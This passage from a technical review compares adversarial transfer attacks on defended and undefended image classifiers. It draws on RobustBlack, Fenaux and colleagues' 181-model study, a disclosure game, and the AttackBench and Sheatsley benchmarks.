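| LGV | 90.11% | 1.33% | 99.66% | 15.16% |
| **Hybrid attacks** | | | | |
| BASES | 81.08% | 2.83% | 99.56% | 13.76% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 3.56% | 99.84% | 32.67% |

At 4/255, the average success rate of these eleven attacks is 65.4% on the undefended network and 2.0% on the defended one. Djilani and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes the network's answer, so the defended network's errors on unmodified images do not inflate the 2.0%.

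The ranges of success rates on the two networks overlap when all thirteen attacks are included. UAP and SignFlip, the two weakest attacks on the undefended network, did no better there than Square did on the defended one. These three results alone cause the overlap. The other eleven attacks all succeeded on more than 40% of images on the undefended network. Among the eleven attacks in the table, the ranges do not overlap at either budget, or at 8/255, where the lowest undefended rate is 25.70% and the highest defended rate is 9.52%.

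Taken literally, the survey's claim about the best and worst attacks therefore fails in this experiment, but only because the set includes two attacks that are weak even without a defence and one that did unusually well against adversarial training. The claim holds easily for the attacks a researcher would be likely to choose after testing on an undefended network. The paired results are better evidence than the ranges, because every attack except SignFlip lost about four fifths or more of its undefended success rate. Square lost the smallest share of these twelve and kept about 20%.

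Square's result is also a reason to doubt advice based on undefended models. Zheng and colleagues considered hybrids, which combine queries with surrogate models, the most promising query attacks that receive class scores. On the undefended ResNet-50, both hybrids were more successful than Square. On the defended version, Square's success rate was more than four times TREMBA's, although TREMBA could send about four times as many queries. This is probably because undefended surrogates direct a hybrid attack towards changes that a defended model resists, whereas Square uses only the target's outputs.

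### Why the LGV figures differ

Djilani and colleagues report two success rates for LGV on an undefended ResNet-50. The 90.11% rate comes from the paired experiment described here. The 87.39% rate comes from a later experiment on defended surrogates, for which they reran the attacks from an undefended Wide ResNet-101-2 so that the defended and undefended surrogates would have the same architecture. Results for other attacks also suggest that the change of surrogate explains the difference. MI's success rate fell from 57.77% to 51.62%, even though MI has no random element. BASES and TREMBA kept the same surrogates, and their success rates are identical in the two experiments.

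An earlier version of the paper reported a much lower success rate for LGV on the undefended network, 19.81%. Djilani and colleagues later raised the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.1 and saved eight copies of the surrogate per pass through the data instead of two, which probably explains most of the improvement. On the defended network, the success rate went from 1.61% to 1.33%. A researcher who tuned LGV on the undefended network would have more than quadrupled its success rate there without improving it against the defence.

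The paper also gives two figures for Admix on the undefended network at 4/255. The table above uses 77.90%, from the comparison of budgets, but a more detailed table gives 99.95%. The higher figure is probably a mistake, because Admix succeeded on only 98.28% of images at 16/255, and a larger budget should not make the attack weaker.

### Larger budgets and longer attacks

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 increased the average success rate of the eleven attacks to 92.8% on the undefended network and 14.7% on the defended one. The difference between the averages grew from 63 to 78 percentage points, but the ratio of the undefended average to the defended one fell from about 32 to about six, mainly because the undefended rates were already high and had little room to rise.

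Much of what the transfer attacks gained on the defended network may come from the general damage that any strong pattern does to a picture, rather than from the quality of the attacks. Wang and colleagues raised this concern about tests at 16/255. At that strength, UAP's fixed pattern changed the answer for 9.93% of the images, almost as many as MI's 10.52%, even though MI prepares a separate alteration for each image. On the undefended network, MI was still 18 points ahead. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would help settle this.

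TREMBA gained by far the most on the defended network, rising from 3.56% to 32.67%. No other attack in the table exceeded 16%. TREMBA is the only one of the eleven that queries the target thousands of times, which may let it correct for a poor surrogate once the budget is large enough for its alterations to have some effect. The gain may also have arisen because Djilani and colleagues trained its generator at 8/255, which may have made its alterations less suited to the smaller budget.

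Giving the attacks more computation made less difference. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the number of search rounds for TREMBA and the number of PGD steps for BASES. On the defended network, TREMBA's success rate rose to 5.24% and BASES's fell slightly to 2.56%. Both rates were still far below those on the undefended network with the original settings.

At 16/255, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 50 raised the gradient attacks' success rates on the defended ResNet-50 by between 0.8 and 2.6 percentage points. On some stronger defended models, the extra steps slightly lowered an attack's success rate. VMI, for example, fell from 6.45% to 5.52% on ConvNeXt-L, a large defended network, perhaps because the longer attack fitted the image too closely to the surrogate. Stopping the transfer attacks too early is therefore unlikely to explain the low success rates on defended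 models.

Doubling the number of queries at 16/255 raised TREMBA's success rate on the defended ResNet-50 from 32.67% to 37.78%, but raised that of BASES only from 13.76% to 14.05%. The BASES result agrees with a later benchmark, *TransferBench*, in which Brau, Pintor and colleagues (2025) tested similar hybrid attacks in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, some with defended targets. They found that the queries brought little or no benefit over attacks that sent none for refinement, and that the hybrid attacks did not keep their high success rates in harder settings. Queries evidently help only if the target's answers give the attack enough information. Choosing new weights for ten undefended surrogates may not help much if none of them resembles the target.

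### Nine defended models

A single pair of networks could be unusual, so Djilani and colleagues also attacked nine defended models from RobustBench, again at 4/255. They used ten transfer attacks (the nine from the paired experiment plus SGM), BASES, TREMBA, and AutoAttack, which has full access to the target. The table lists the models in order of AutoAttack's success rate and includes the average success rate of the ten transfer attacks, calculated from the individual results.

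| Defended model | AutoAttack | Transfer attacks, average | BASES | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 1.48% | 2.36% | 4.06% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 2.02% | 2.83% | 3.56% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 1.77% | 2.35% | 3.22% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 34.76% | 1.13% | 1.55% | 1.54% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.75% | 1.38% | 1.34% |
| Swin-B | 27.14% | 0.53% | 0.96% | 1.14% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.69% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
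| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.63% | 1.16% | 1.47% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L ensemble | 25.48% | 2.08% | 4.77% | 2.94% |

Every transfer attack succeeded on less than 3% of the images for each of the nine models. Most succeeded on between 1% and 3% against the three ResNets, which had ordinary adversarial training. Most succeeded on less than 1% against the four single ConvNeXt and Swin networks, whose training combined adversarial training with pretraining and heavy data augmentation.

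Models that resisted AutoAttack better usually resisted the other attacks better too, but the pattern does not hold for small differences. AutoAttack was more successful against the defended ResNet-18 than against the two larger ResNets, but the transfer attacks were less successful against it on average. The averages for the four best single networks differ by at most 0.22 points, or about 11 of 5,000 images. Djilani and colleagues repeated each attack with three random seeds and report very small variations, but this measures only the randomness in the attacks. A different sample of images could change the order of these four networks.

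### How much depends on access

Attacks with more access to the defended ResNet-50 succeeded more often. Transfer attacks, which had no access to the target, changed the model's answer on 1% to 3% of the images. Square, with 1,000 queries, did so on 16.06%, and AutoAttack, with access to the parameters, on 43.84%. All these rates are for the same budget and apparently the same network, since the results of BASES and TREMBA are identical in the two experiments.

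Access to the target model helped much less on the undefended ResNet-50 than on the defended version. LGV succeeded on 90.11% of images against the undefended model without access, so full access could have added at most ten points. On the defended version, the difference between the best transfer attack and AutoAttack was about 41 points. An attacker without access can still succeed against an undefended model by preparing images on another undefended model, but this works badly when the target has had adversarial training.

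The apparent benefit of the defence therefore depends heavily on the attacker. Adversarial training reduced the highest success rate of these transfer attacks from about 90% to less than 3%. It reduced the rate to about a fifth against Square, and to about half against an attacker with full access. If tested only with transfer attacks, adversarial training would look like an almost complete solution, but AutoAttack still changed the network's answer on more than 40% of images.

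The transfer attacks had low success partly because they used undefended surrogates, since Djilani and colleagues later had more success against defended models with defended surrogates. The gap between 3% and 44% therefore reflects both the lack of access and a poor choice of surrogate. An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended may also use an undefended surrogate, but someone testing a defence has no reason to.

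These results also help explain the overlap in the survey's ImageNet results, where ACG had full access to its defended targets and LGV had no access to its undefended ones. In the paired experiment, LGV had no access to either network, and its success rate was almost 99% lower on the defended one. ACG's greater access hid most of this difference in the survey.

### An ensemble with an undefended member

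The ensemble in the last row of the table ranked second on the RobustBench leaderboard, and AutoAttack succeeded less often against it than against any other model. But the transfer attacks had their highest average success rate against the ensemble, and BASES was more successful against it than against the plain adversarially trained ResNets. Djilani and colleagues attribute this to the ensemble's combination of a defended Swin-L with an undefended ConvNeXtV2-L, included to improve accuracy on unaltered images. Attack images prepared on undefended surrogates are likely to fool the undefended member, and its wrong answer sometimes determines the ensemble's prediction.

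Adding the undefended member to the defended Swin-L raised the average success rate of transfer attacks from 0.69% to 2.08%, and that of BASES from 1.26% to 4.77%, but hardly changed AutoAttack's. AutoAttack already succeeded on about a quarter of the images against Swin-L alone, so its results could easily hide a weakness that affects only a few per cent of images, especially if combining the models also helped slightly elsewhere. Transfer attacks almost always failed against Swin-L alone, so the same weakness tripled their success rate.

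The ensemble was still far harder to attack than an undefended network, and at the larger budget of 16/255 it was no longer easier to attack than the ResNets. MI succeeded on 6.23% of images against the ensemble, 11.24% against the defended ResNet-50 and 3.43% against Swin-L alone. AutoAttack's ranking was therefore a reasonable guide to resistance against strong distortions, but at 4/255 it did not reflect a weakness that an attacker could exploit without knowing the ensemble's parameters.

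## Nine attacks on 181 models, with defended and undefended surrogates

The transfer attacks on the two ResNet-50 networks all used undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues prepared each attack on both undefended and defended surrogates, which helps to separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the surrogate. They released the full study in November 2025 and presented a short version in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They mainly wanted to know whether a company weakens its classifier by revealing that it has a defence, but their measurements also test the claim that Fenaux and Kerschbaum made in their survey.

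### Models, attacks and surrogates

Fenaux and colleagues collected 190 public models and dropped nine that did not work with every attack, which left 92 undefended models and 89 defended ones from RobustBench. They used 18 of these as surrogates and the rest as targets, so no attack was tested on the model used to create it. The targets were 12 undefended and 66 defended models for CIFAR-10, and 68 undefended and 17 defended models for ImageNet. They used the usual perturbation budgets, 8/255 on 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on 5,000 for ImageNet.

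Six of the nine attacks also appear in the survey or in *RobustBlack*: Admix, VNI, LGV, BIA, SSAH and AutoAttack. SSAH and AutoAttack are white-box attacks, but here they ran on surrogates. Of the other three, OPS transforms the image before computing gradients, PGN looks for an alteration that produces a high loss even when changed slightly, and CDTP trains a generator, as BIA does.

VNI turned out to be the most important of the nine. At each step it corrects the gradient using a term that Wang and colleagues give in their review of transfer attacks:

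V(x) = E[ ∇L(f(x′), y) ] − ∇L(f(x), y).

Here x′ is a random point near the current image x, and E is the average over such points. Adding V(x) to the gradient at x gives the average gradient of the neighbourhood, which depends less on the surrogate's irregularities at any one point. VNI also computes its gradients at the point where momentum is about to move the image.

Fenaux and colleagues ran each attack with four kinds of surrogate, one undefended and three defended. For the undefended kind, they used the models named in the attack's original paper where possible, and a default set otherwise. The defended surrogates were the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended models, ranked by accuracy under AutoAttack. All nine attacks therefore used the same defended surrogates but not necessarily the same undefended ones, which may explain some of the differences between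 attacks.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives the added error in percentage points, averaged over the targets. It leaves out the results of the least and most robust surrogates on undefended targets. The benign error was 5.98% for the undefended targets and 12.28% for the defended ones.

| Attack | Undefended targets, undefended surrogate | Undefended targets, median defended surrogate | Defended targets, undefended surrogate | Defended targets, least robust defended surrogate | Defended targets, median defended surrogate | Defended targets, most robust defended surrogate |
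|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | 92.45 | 85.91 | 3.06 | 9.28 | 6.37 | 3.80 |
| AutoAttack | 90.59 | 10.57 | 1.59 | 6.89 | 12.77 | 11.64 |
| Admix | 90.28 | 19.86 | 4.25 | 11.72 | 15.56 | 15.51 |
| PGN | 89.42 | 19.52 | 3.74 | 10.61 | 16.02 | 13.55 |
| OPS | 81.61 | 9.55 | 4.61 | 9.12 | 10.12 | 10.64 |
| VNI | 79.57 | 23.84 | 3.40 | 10.33 | 17.19 | 15.56 |
| CDTP | 75.78 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 2.92 | 1.65 | 2.43 |
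| BIA | 39.90 | 9.40 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| SSAH | 3.28 | 7.44 | 0.14 | 2.30 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 71.43 | 20.85 | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |

The best attack on defended models, VNI with the median defended surrogate, added 17.19 points. On undefended models, attacks with undefended surrogates added between 3.28 and 92.45 points. Only SSAH, the weakest of these, scored below VNI's 17.19, but that makes the survey's claim that the best attack on defended models scores below the worst attack on undefended ones false if taken literally. The next weakest attack, BIA, added 39.90 points, more than twice VNI's result.

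In the survey, SSAH had access to the target's parameters. Without them it had little effect, probably because its alterations are fitted to one network's internal representation. BIA added an average of 39.90 points over 12 models at a slightly smaller budget, close to the 41.0 points it had added in the survey. The survey's figure came from a single custom model, but this average suggests that it was about right.

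The claim depends on the attacker choosing a suitable surrogate. With the median defended surrogate, five of the nine attacks added less than 17.19 points to the error of the undefended models. An attacker who wrongly expects a defence can therefore do worse against an undefended model than a well-prepared attacker does against a defended one. These figures are also averages over many targets, and results for individual defended and undefended models may overlap even where the averages do not, as they did in the survey.

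The measured gap also depends on the surrogate. With undefended surrogates throughout, the nine attacks added an average of 71.43 points on undefended targets and 2.54 on defended ones, a ratio of about 28. Using the median defended surrogate against the defended targets raises the second figure to 9.00 and lowers the ratio to about eight. The defence still makes a large difference, but much of the 28-fold gap came from using undefended surrogates to attack defended models.

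### Results on ImageNet

The ImageNet table has the same layout. The benign error was 24.22% for the undefended targets and 28.34% for the defended ones. A negative figure means the targets made slightly fewer mistakes on the attacked images than on the originals.

| Attack | Undefended targets, undefended surrogate | Undefended targets, median defended surrogate | Defended targets, undefended surrogate | Defended targets, least robust defended surrogate | Defended targets, median defended surrogate | Defended targets, most robust defended surrogate |
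|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 46.87 | 9.20 | 2.15 | 5.53 | 7.61 | 8.15 |
| OPS | 43.74 | 7.24 | 3.67 | 4.75 | 6.77 | 7.12 |
| PGN | 41.44 | 9.52 | 1.88 | 6.28 | 7.66 | 6.99 |
| CDTP | 38.99 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 1.68 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| LGV | 38.91 | 30.76 | 1.94 | 2.19 | 2.54 | 4.13 |
| VNI | 33.94 | 10.62 | 1.67 | 6.01 | 8.07 | 7.71 |
| AutoAttack | 27.01 | 4.46 | 0.92 | 2.13 | 4.75 | 4.88 |
| BIA | 26.32 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.65 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
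| SSAH | 1.64 | −0.18 | 1.46 | 1.45 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Mean | 33.21 | 8.16 | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

Here Admix has the best result on defended models, 8.15 points, just ahead of VNI's 8.07. On undefended models, the results with undefended surrogates range from 1.64 points for SSAH to 46.87. SSAH is again the only attack below the best defended result. The next lowest is BIA at 26.32 points, about three times Admix's result on defended models.

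Both columns are lower than on CIFAR-10, partly because the budget is half as large, but the ratio between them is nearly the same. The average added error is 33.21 points for undefended targets attacked with undefended surrogates and 4.22 points for defended targets attacked with the median defended surrogate, again a factor of about eight. With undefended surrogates for both kinds of target, the factor is about 20.

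### How the order of the attacks changes

On CIFAR-10, LGV is the strongest attack on undefended models with undefended surrogates, but only the sixth strongest on defended models with the median defended surrogate. VNI moves the other way, from sixth to first. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such orders agree overall:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here n is the number of attacks and d is the difference between an attack's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. LGV and VNI each move five places and each add 25 to the sum of d². AutoAttack falls from second to fourth and PGN rises from fourth to second, adding 4 each. The other five attacks keep their ranks. The sum is 58, so ρ = 1 − 348/720, or about 0.52.

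Most of this agreement comes from CDTP, BIA and SSAH, the three weakest attacks in both rankings. Among the six strongest, ρ is about −0.66, so attacks that ranked higher on undefended models tended, if anything, to rank lower on defended ones. Six attacks are too few to show that the rankings are generally opposed, and the top four differ by only about three points on undefended models. But LGV's fall matters in practice, because a researcher who chose it for its first place on undefended models would add 6.37 points of error on the defended models, compared with 17.19 for VNI.

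The change of surrogate only partly explains the new order. When the attacks use undefended surrogates against the defended models too, OPS comes first, LGV fifth and AutoAttack sixth. The correlation between this order and the one on undefended models is 0.55 for all nine attacks and −0.54 for the strongest six.

On ImageNet, attack results on undefended targets with undefended surrogates have a correlation of about 0.58 with results on defended targets with the median defended surrogate. For the six attacks that are strongest on undefended models, the correlation is close to zero (−0.09). VNI again rises from sixth on undefended targets to first on defended ones, although it leads PGN and Admix by less than half a point.

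### How much undefended surrogates understate the threat

The best attack on defended CIFAR-10 models with an undefended surrogate was OPS, which added 4.61 points. With a defended surrogate, the best was VNI, which added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as many. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that tests limited to undefended surrogates had underestimated transfer attacks by up to this factor. The comparison is fair because it uses the best available attack in each case.

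The factor applies to added error, however. Total error under attack rose from 16.89% to 29.47%, a factor of only 1.74, because both figures include the 12.28% of images that the models got wrong without an attack. For ImageNet, the reported factor is 2.15, derived from a game between attacker and defender. Dividing the best added errors in the table, 8.15 and 3.67, gives 2.22.

Two other multiples in their text do not match their table. They describe VNI's rise on CIFAR-10 from 3.40 to 17.19 points as roughly fourfold, and its rise on ImageNet from 1.66 to 8.07 as 3.86-fold (the table has 1.67 rather than 1.66). The final values are about 5.1 and 4.8 times the starting ones. They appear to have divided the increase by the starting value, so a doubling would count as one. By that method, the multiple of 3.73 would be 2.73.

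Fenaux and colleagues use a broader comparison in the conference version, averaging over all nine attacks and all three defended surrogates. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the average added error is 8.1 points with defended surrogates and 2.5 with undefended ones, a ratio of 3.2. They recommend that anyone developing a transfer attack, or a defence against one, include defended surrogates in the tests. Few had done so before. For example, the review by Wang and colleagues used an undefended ResNet-50 by default.

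### Why a defended surrogate suits a defended target

A transfer attack follows the surrogate's gradient in the hope that the same changes will also increase the target's loss. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an image x, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately

L_t(x + δ) ≈ L_t(x) + g_t · δ.

If δ is a step of length η in the direction of g_s, the increase is

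η ‖g_t‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular, in which case the step does nothing to the target. Researchers use the average cosine over many images as a measure of gradient similarity. The formula is only a rough guide to real attacks, which take several steps and often use only the signs of the gradient.

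Djilani and colleagues measured gradient similarity on 1,000 ImageNet images for every surrogate-target pair in their experiments. Defended targets had gradients more similar to those of defended surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even when the defended surrogate was very different from the target in architecture and size.

The artificial example of Tsipras and colleagues suggests why. An attack prepared on an undefended classifier alters the weak features, and these changes have no effect on a defended target that does not use them. A defended surrogate does not use them either, so an attack prepared on it has to alter the features that the target does use.

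Earlier work had linked gradient similarity to transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that, among classifiers of handwritten digits, surrogates and targets with more similar gradients also had more similar best perturbations. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that attack success was highly correlated with gradient similarity and with the surrogate's smoothness, meaning how little its gradient changes near the image. Both were better predictors than other properties of the surrogate, such as its accuracy.

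The formula also helps explain why defended models remain hard to attack even from a suitable surrogate. The increase in loss depends on the length of the target's gradient as well as the angle, so *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* describes gradient similarity as only a relative measure. In their work on shared vulnerabilities, Wang and colleagues found that the gradient values of defended classifiers are much more concentrated around zero than those of undefended ones. With such small gradients, even a step in the right direction raises the loss only a little.

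In a test by Wang and colleagues, whether the surrogate had a defence mattered more than whether it had the same architecture as the target. They attacked a defended ResNet-50 at 4/255, using 500 images. PGD images from an undefended ResNet-50 fooled it only 0.4% of the time, while PGD images from three other defended networks, all with different architectures, fooled it between 6.8% and 7.4% of the time. Six more elaborate attacks also did badly when they used the undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with success rates of 0.6% to 2.2%.

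A more robust surrogate does not necessarily make an attack more successful. Fenaux and colleagues sorted the defended CIFAR-10 models into ten groups by their accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one model at random from each group, and used it to attack the other defended models. For the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten surrogates, though, a correlation of 0.5 could reflect chance or a real, moderate effect, so the experiment mainly rules out a very strong relationship.

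### Defended surrogates in *RobustBlack*

Djilani and colleagues had already tried defended surrogates on ImageNet. They used fewer targets, but their surrogates were more closely matched. For single-surrogate attacks, they compared an undefended Wide ResNet-101-2 with a defended one. For BASES and TREMBA, they replaced the usual undefended surrogates with the defended Wide ResNet and a defended Swin-B. The table gives success rates at 4/255 for seven of the eleven attacks, counting every changed answer as a success. The first figure in each cell is for undefended surrogates and the second is for defended ones.

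| Attack | Undefended ResNet-50 | Defended ResNet-18 | Defended Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 51.62% → 15.96% | 0.98% → 12.44% | 0.51% → 8.94% |
| Admix | 64.75% → 15.22% | 1.88% → 14.40% | 0.93% → 8.21% |
| GHOST | 49.36% → 17.95% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 0.53% → 8.16% |
| UAP | 7.11% → 0.73% | 0.83% → 0.79% | 0.18% → 0.31% |
| LGV | 87.39% → 81.34% | 2.17% → 2.78% | 1.10% → 1.57% |
| BASES | 81.08% → 17.94% | 2.36% → 11.95% | 1.26% → 12.55% |
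| TREMBA | 89.56% → 67.54% | 4.06% → 10.58% | 1.25% → 4.40% |

Over all eleven attacks and four defended targets, defended surrogates raised the average success rate from 1.5% to 7.9%. On the undefended ResNet-50, they lowered it from 60.1% to 24.9%. With the better kind of surrogate for each target, attacks succeeded about eight times as often against the undefended network as against the defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues found a similar ratio, although the two studies used different attacks and measured success differently.

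On Swin-L, the most robust single network in the experiment, BASES had the best result, rising from 1.26% to 12.55%. It had some help from Swin-B, one of its two defended surrogates, which came from the same research team as Swin-L and had the same kind of architecture and training. But MI, which used only the Wide ResNet, still rose from 0.51% to 8.94%, so most of the improvement apparently does not require a surrogate so similar to the target.

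These results also help separate the effect of access from the effect of the surrogate. AutoAttack, which had access to Swin-L's parameters, succeeded on 25.98% of images. BASES's success rate was 24.7 points lower with undefended surrogates, and using defended surrogates raised it by 11.3 points. On the defended ResNet-18, the best attack with a defended surrogate reached 14.40%, compared with AutoAttack's 50.53%. Withholding a defended model's parameters from attackers therefore still protects it, but less than tests with undefended surrogates suggest.

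LGV gained almost nothing from a defended surrogate because its extra training destroys the defence, so the attack in effect uses an undefended surrogate. Djilani and colleagues used AutoAttack to test ten copies that this training had produced from the defended Wide ResNet, and the accuracy of every copy fell to 0%. Ten networks that GHOST had derived from the same surrogate kept an average accuracy of 51.54%.

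This probably also explains LGV's unusual results in the larger study. With the median defended surrogate, LGV still added 85.91 points on undefended CIFAR-10 models, while no other attack added more than 24. On defended models, it fell behind the attacks that don't modify the surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues suggest the same explanation but did not test the retrained surrogates.

The ensemble with an undefended member was easier to attack than Swin-L alone when the surrogates were undefended, but slightly harder when the surrogate was the defended Wide ResNet. With that surrogate, MI succeeded on 7.59% of images against the ensemble and 8.94% against Swin-L.

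### A larger budget

In December 2025, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported a much stronger effect in *Defense That Attacks*. They used 36 network architectures, each in an undefended and an adversarially trained version. For the main comparison, they prepared attack images on four small surrogate networks of each kind and tested them on eight larger networks of each kind, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack, MIG, averages the surrogate's gradients over a series of images that brighten from black to the original, and adds momentum.

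The next table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack. The added error is the difference between that figure and the average accuracy on unaltered images, which is 78.3% for the undefended targets and 64.3% for the defended ones.

| Surrogate | Undefended targets, accuracy | Undefended targets, added error | Defended targets, accuracy | Defended targets, added error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
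| Undefended | 32.88% | 45.4 points | 48.09% | 16.2 points |
| Defended | 26.58% | 51.7 points | 13.16% | 51.2 points |

Awad and colleagues emphasise that accuracy is lowest, at 13.16%, when defended surrogates are used to attack other defended models. They call this a paradox because adversarial training appears to produce models that are good surrogates for attacking one another. But the defended surrogates added about as much error to defended targets as to undefended ones. The defended targets ended with lower accuracy because they started lower, although they also lost a larger share of their correct answers (80% compared with 66%).

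Measured by added error, adversarial training gave no protection in this experiment against an attacker with a defended surrogate. This is consistent with the other two studies, despite appearing to contradict them, because the defences here were weak for the attack's budget. Awad and colleagues had trained the models against perturbations of 2/255, an eighth of that budget. Even at 5/255, white-box PGD reduced the accuracy of the eight defended targets to between 6% and 13%. Images made with undefended surrogates under the same budget as the main attack added only 16.2 percentage points of error on the same targets, so general damage to the images cannot explain the whole result. The surrogate must account for most of the remaining 35 points.

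The larger budget may also explain why defended surrogates did better than undefended ones even against undefended targets, the reverse of the results at 4/255 and 8/255. Wang and colleagues saw something similar at 16/255 in their work on shared vulnerabilities. PGD images from a defended Swin-B fooled undefended classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, while those from an undefended ResNet-50 did so 6.2% of the time. Perhaps a defended surrogate directs the attack towards features that matter to every model but are too robust for a small budget to disturb.

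Awad and colleagues offer a similar explanation, based on which pixels most influenced a network's answer. For a picture of an ostrich, a defended network relied on the head, body and legs, while an undefended one relied on feather texture and patches of background. If all defended networks rely on the visible parts of the object, a change that disrupts those parts should fool many of them. A few pictures are not enough to establish this explanation, but it is consistent with the gradient measurements of Djilani and colleagues.

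### The cost of revealing a defence

If an attacker does best by matching the target, knowing whether the target is defended should help. Fenaux and colleagues estimated how much it helps by modeling the choice as a game in which the attacker picks an undefended or defended surrogate and the defender picks an undefended or defended target. The attacker tries to maximize the error under attack, which the defender tries to minimize. The outcomes for VNI, with the median defended surrogate, are as follows.

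| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, undefended target | ImageNet, defended target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, the defender does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses, though by only 0.35 points if the surrogate is defended. The attacker can work this out and will use a defended surrogate, so the error is 29.47% whether or not the defender reveals the choice of model.

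On ImageNet, neither player has a choice that is always best. If the attacker uses a defended surrogate, the defender does better with an undefended model, because its lower benign error outweighs the extra mistakes the attack causes. But if the defender uses an undefended model, the attacker should switch to an undefended surrogate, and then the defender should switch to a defended model. The solution is for both to choose at random, with probabilities the other can't exploit.

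Let p be the probability that the defender uses an undefended model. The attacker gains nothing by preferring one surrogate to the other when

58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.215. The expected error is then 36.07%. The same calculation for the attacker gives a probability of 5.3% for the undefended surrogate. If the defender instead has to choose one model and reveal it, the best choice is the defended one, and the attacker responds with a defended surrogate. The error is then 36.41%, so disclosure costs 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 images. Using the least or most robust defended surrogate in place of the median one changes this cost to 0.53 or 0.41 points.

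Across the nine attacks and two datasets, disclosure increased the error in 11 of 18 games, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. The average increase in those games was 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. An attacker who can also choose among the nine attacks gains nothing from disclosure on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. However, disclosure can never help the defender under the rules of the game, so the effect could not have gone the other way, and the measured effect is very small.

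Strictly, these figures measure how much a defender loses by not choosing its model at random. A defender on ImageNet could announce that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, without saying when, and the expected error would stay at 36.07%. A company that always uses the same defended model gains nothing in this game by keeping that secret, since an attacker who expects a defence will almost always prepare for one.

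Keeping a defence secret helps a company much more against an attacker who does not expect one. Such an attacker would use VNI with an undefended surrogate and cause an error of 15.68% on the defended CIFAR-10 models. If the attacker learned of the defence and switched to a defended surrogate, the error would rise to 29.47%, an increase of 13.8 points. On ImageNet, the increase would be 6.4 points.

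## Whether the ranking of attacks survives a defence

Even if results on undefended models greatly overstate how often an attack will succeed, they could still help a researcher choose between attacks if the ranking stays similar on defended models. The evidence so far suggests that it may not. SSAH fooled an undefended network almost every time but did much worse than A³ on the TRADES model, and LGV and VNI swapped first and sixth place on CIFAR-10. These comparisons cover only a few attacks, and larger benchmarks give a better view of the whole ranking.

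White-box attacks mostly have success rates too close to 100% on undefended models to be ranked by them. One alternative is to compare the smallest perturbations with which each attack succeeds.

### Attacks built from parts

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) made an early large comparison of this kind in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They broke down eight well-known white-box attacks and found that each combined options for the same few components. An attack needs a loss (four options), a rule for weighting the pixels by their influence (three), a way of measuring the perturbation (three) and a method for taking steps (four). It can also start from a random point, rewrite the pixel values so that they cannot leave the valid range, or do both. Combining these options gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

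To rank the attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues plotted the model's accuracy under each attack against the budget. They then took the lowest accuracy under any attack at each budget and called the resulting curve the Pareto Ensemble Attack. The smaller the area between an attack's curve and this one, the higher the attack ranks. None of the 576 attacks was best at every budget.

Sheatsley and colleagues compared attacks on seven datasets, three of images and the rest of records such as network traffic and malware. Each dataset had an ordinary model and one with PGD-based adversarial training. They concluded that the ranking of attacks depends heavily on the data, the limits set for the attacker and whether the model is defended. The data and the attacker's limits mattered most when the model was defended. The benefit of a single attack component could also depend on context, so a component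 that helps against undefended models may not be worth including against defended ones.

Their results for handwritten digits also show that a ranking can change without any defence. When they ranked attacks by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%, DeepFool and FAB came 136th and 137th of 192 because neither reduced accuracy that far. Yet both had cut accuracy sharply with almost no perturbation, and Sheatsley and colleagues considered them clearly superior from the full curves. PGD came 49th by the same criterion, although it needed only about 20% more budget than the best of the well-known attacks.

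### How AttackBench scores an attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) developed a similar measure in *AttackBench*, which is more useful here because it covers only image classifiers and gives separate results for each model. They tested 102 implementations of 20 white-box attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' creators. The targets were five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, with one undefended model in each group.

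AttackBench gives every attack the same amount of computation by wrapping the model in code that counts requests for predictions and gradients. After 2,000 requests for an image, the code returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but makes no more progress. The code also keeps the smallest successful perturbation, since many implementations return only the last one. AttackBench runs attacks designed for a fixed perturbation size at several sizes in turn to find the smallest at which they succeed.

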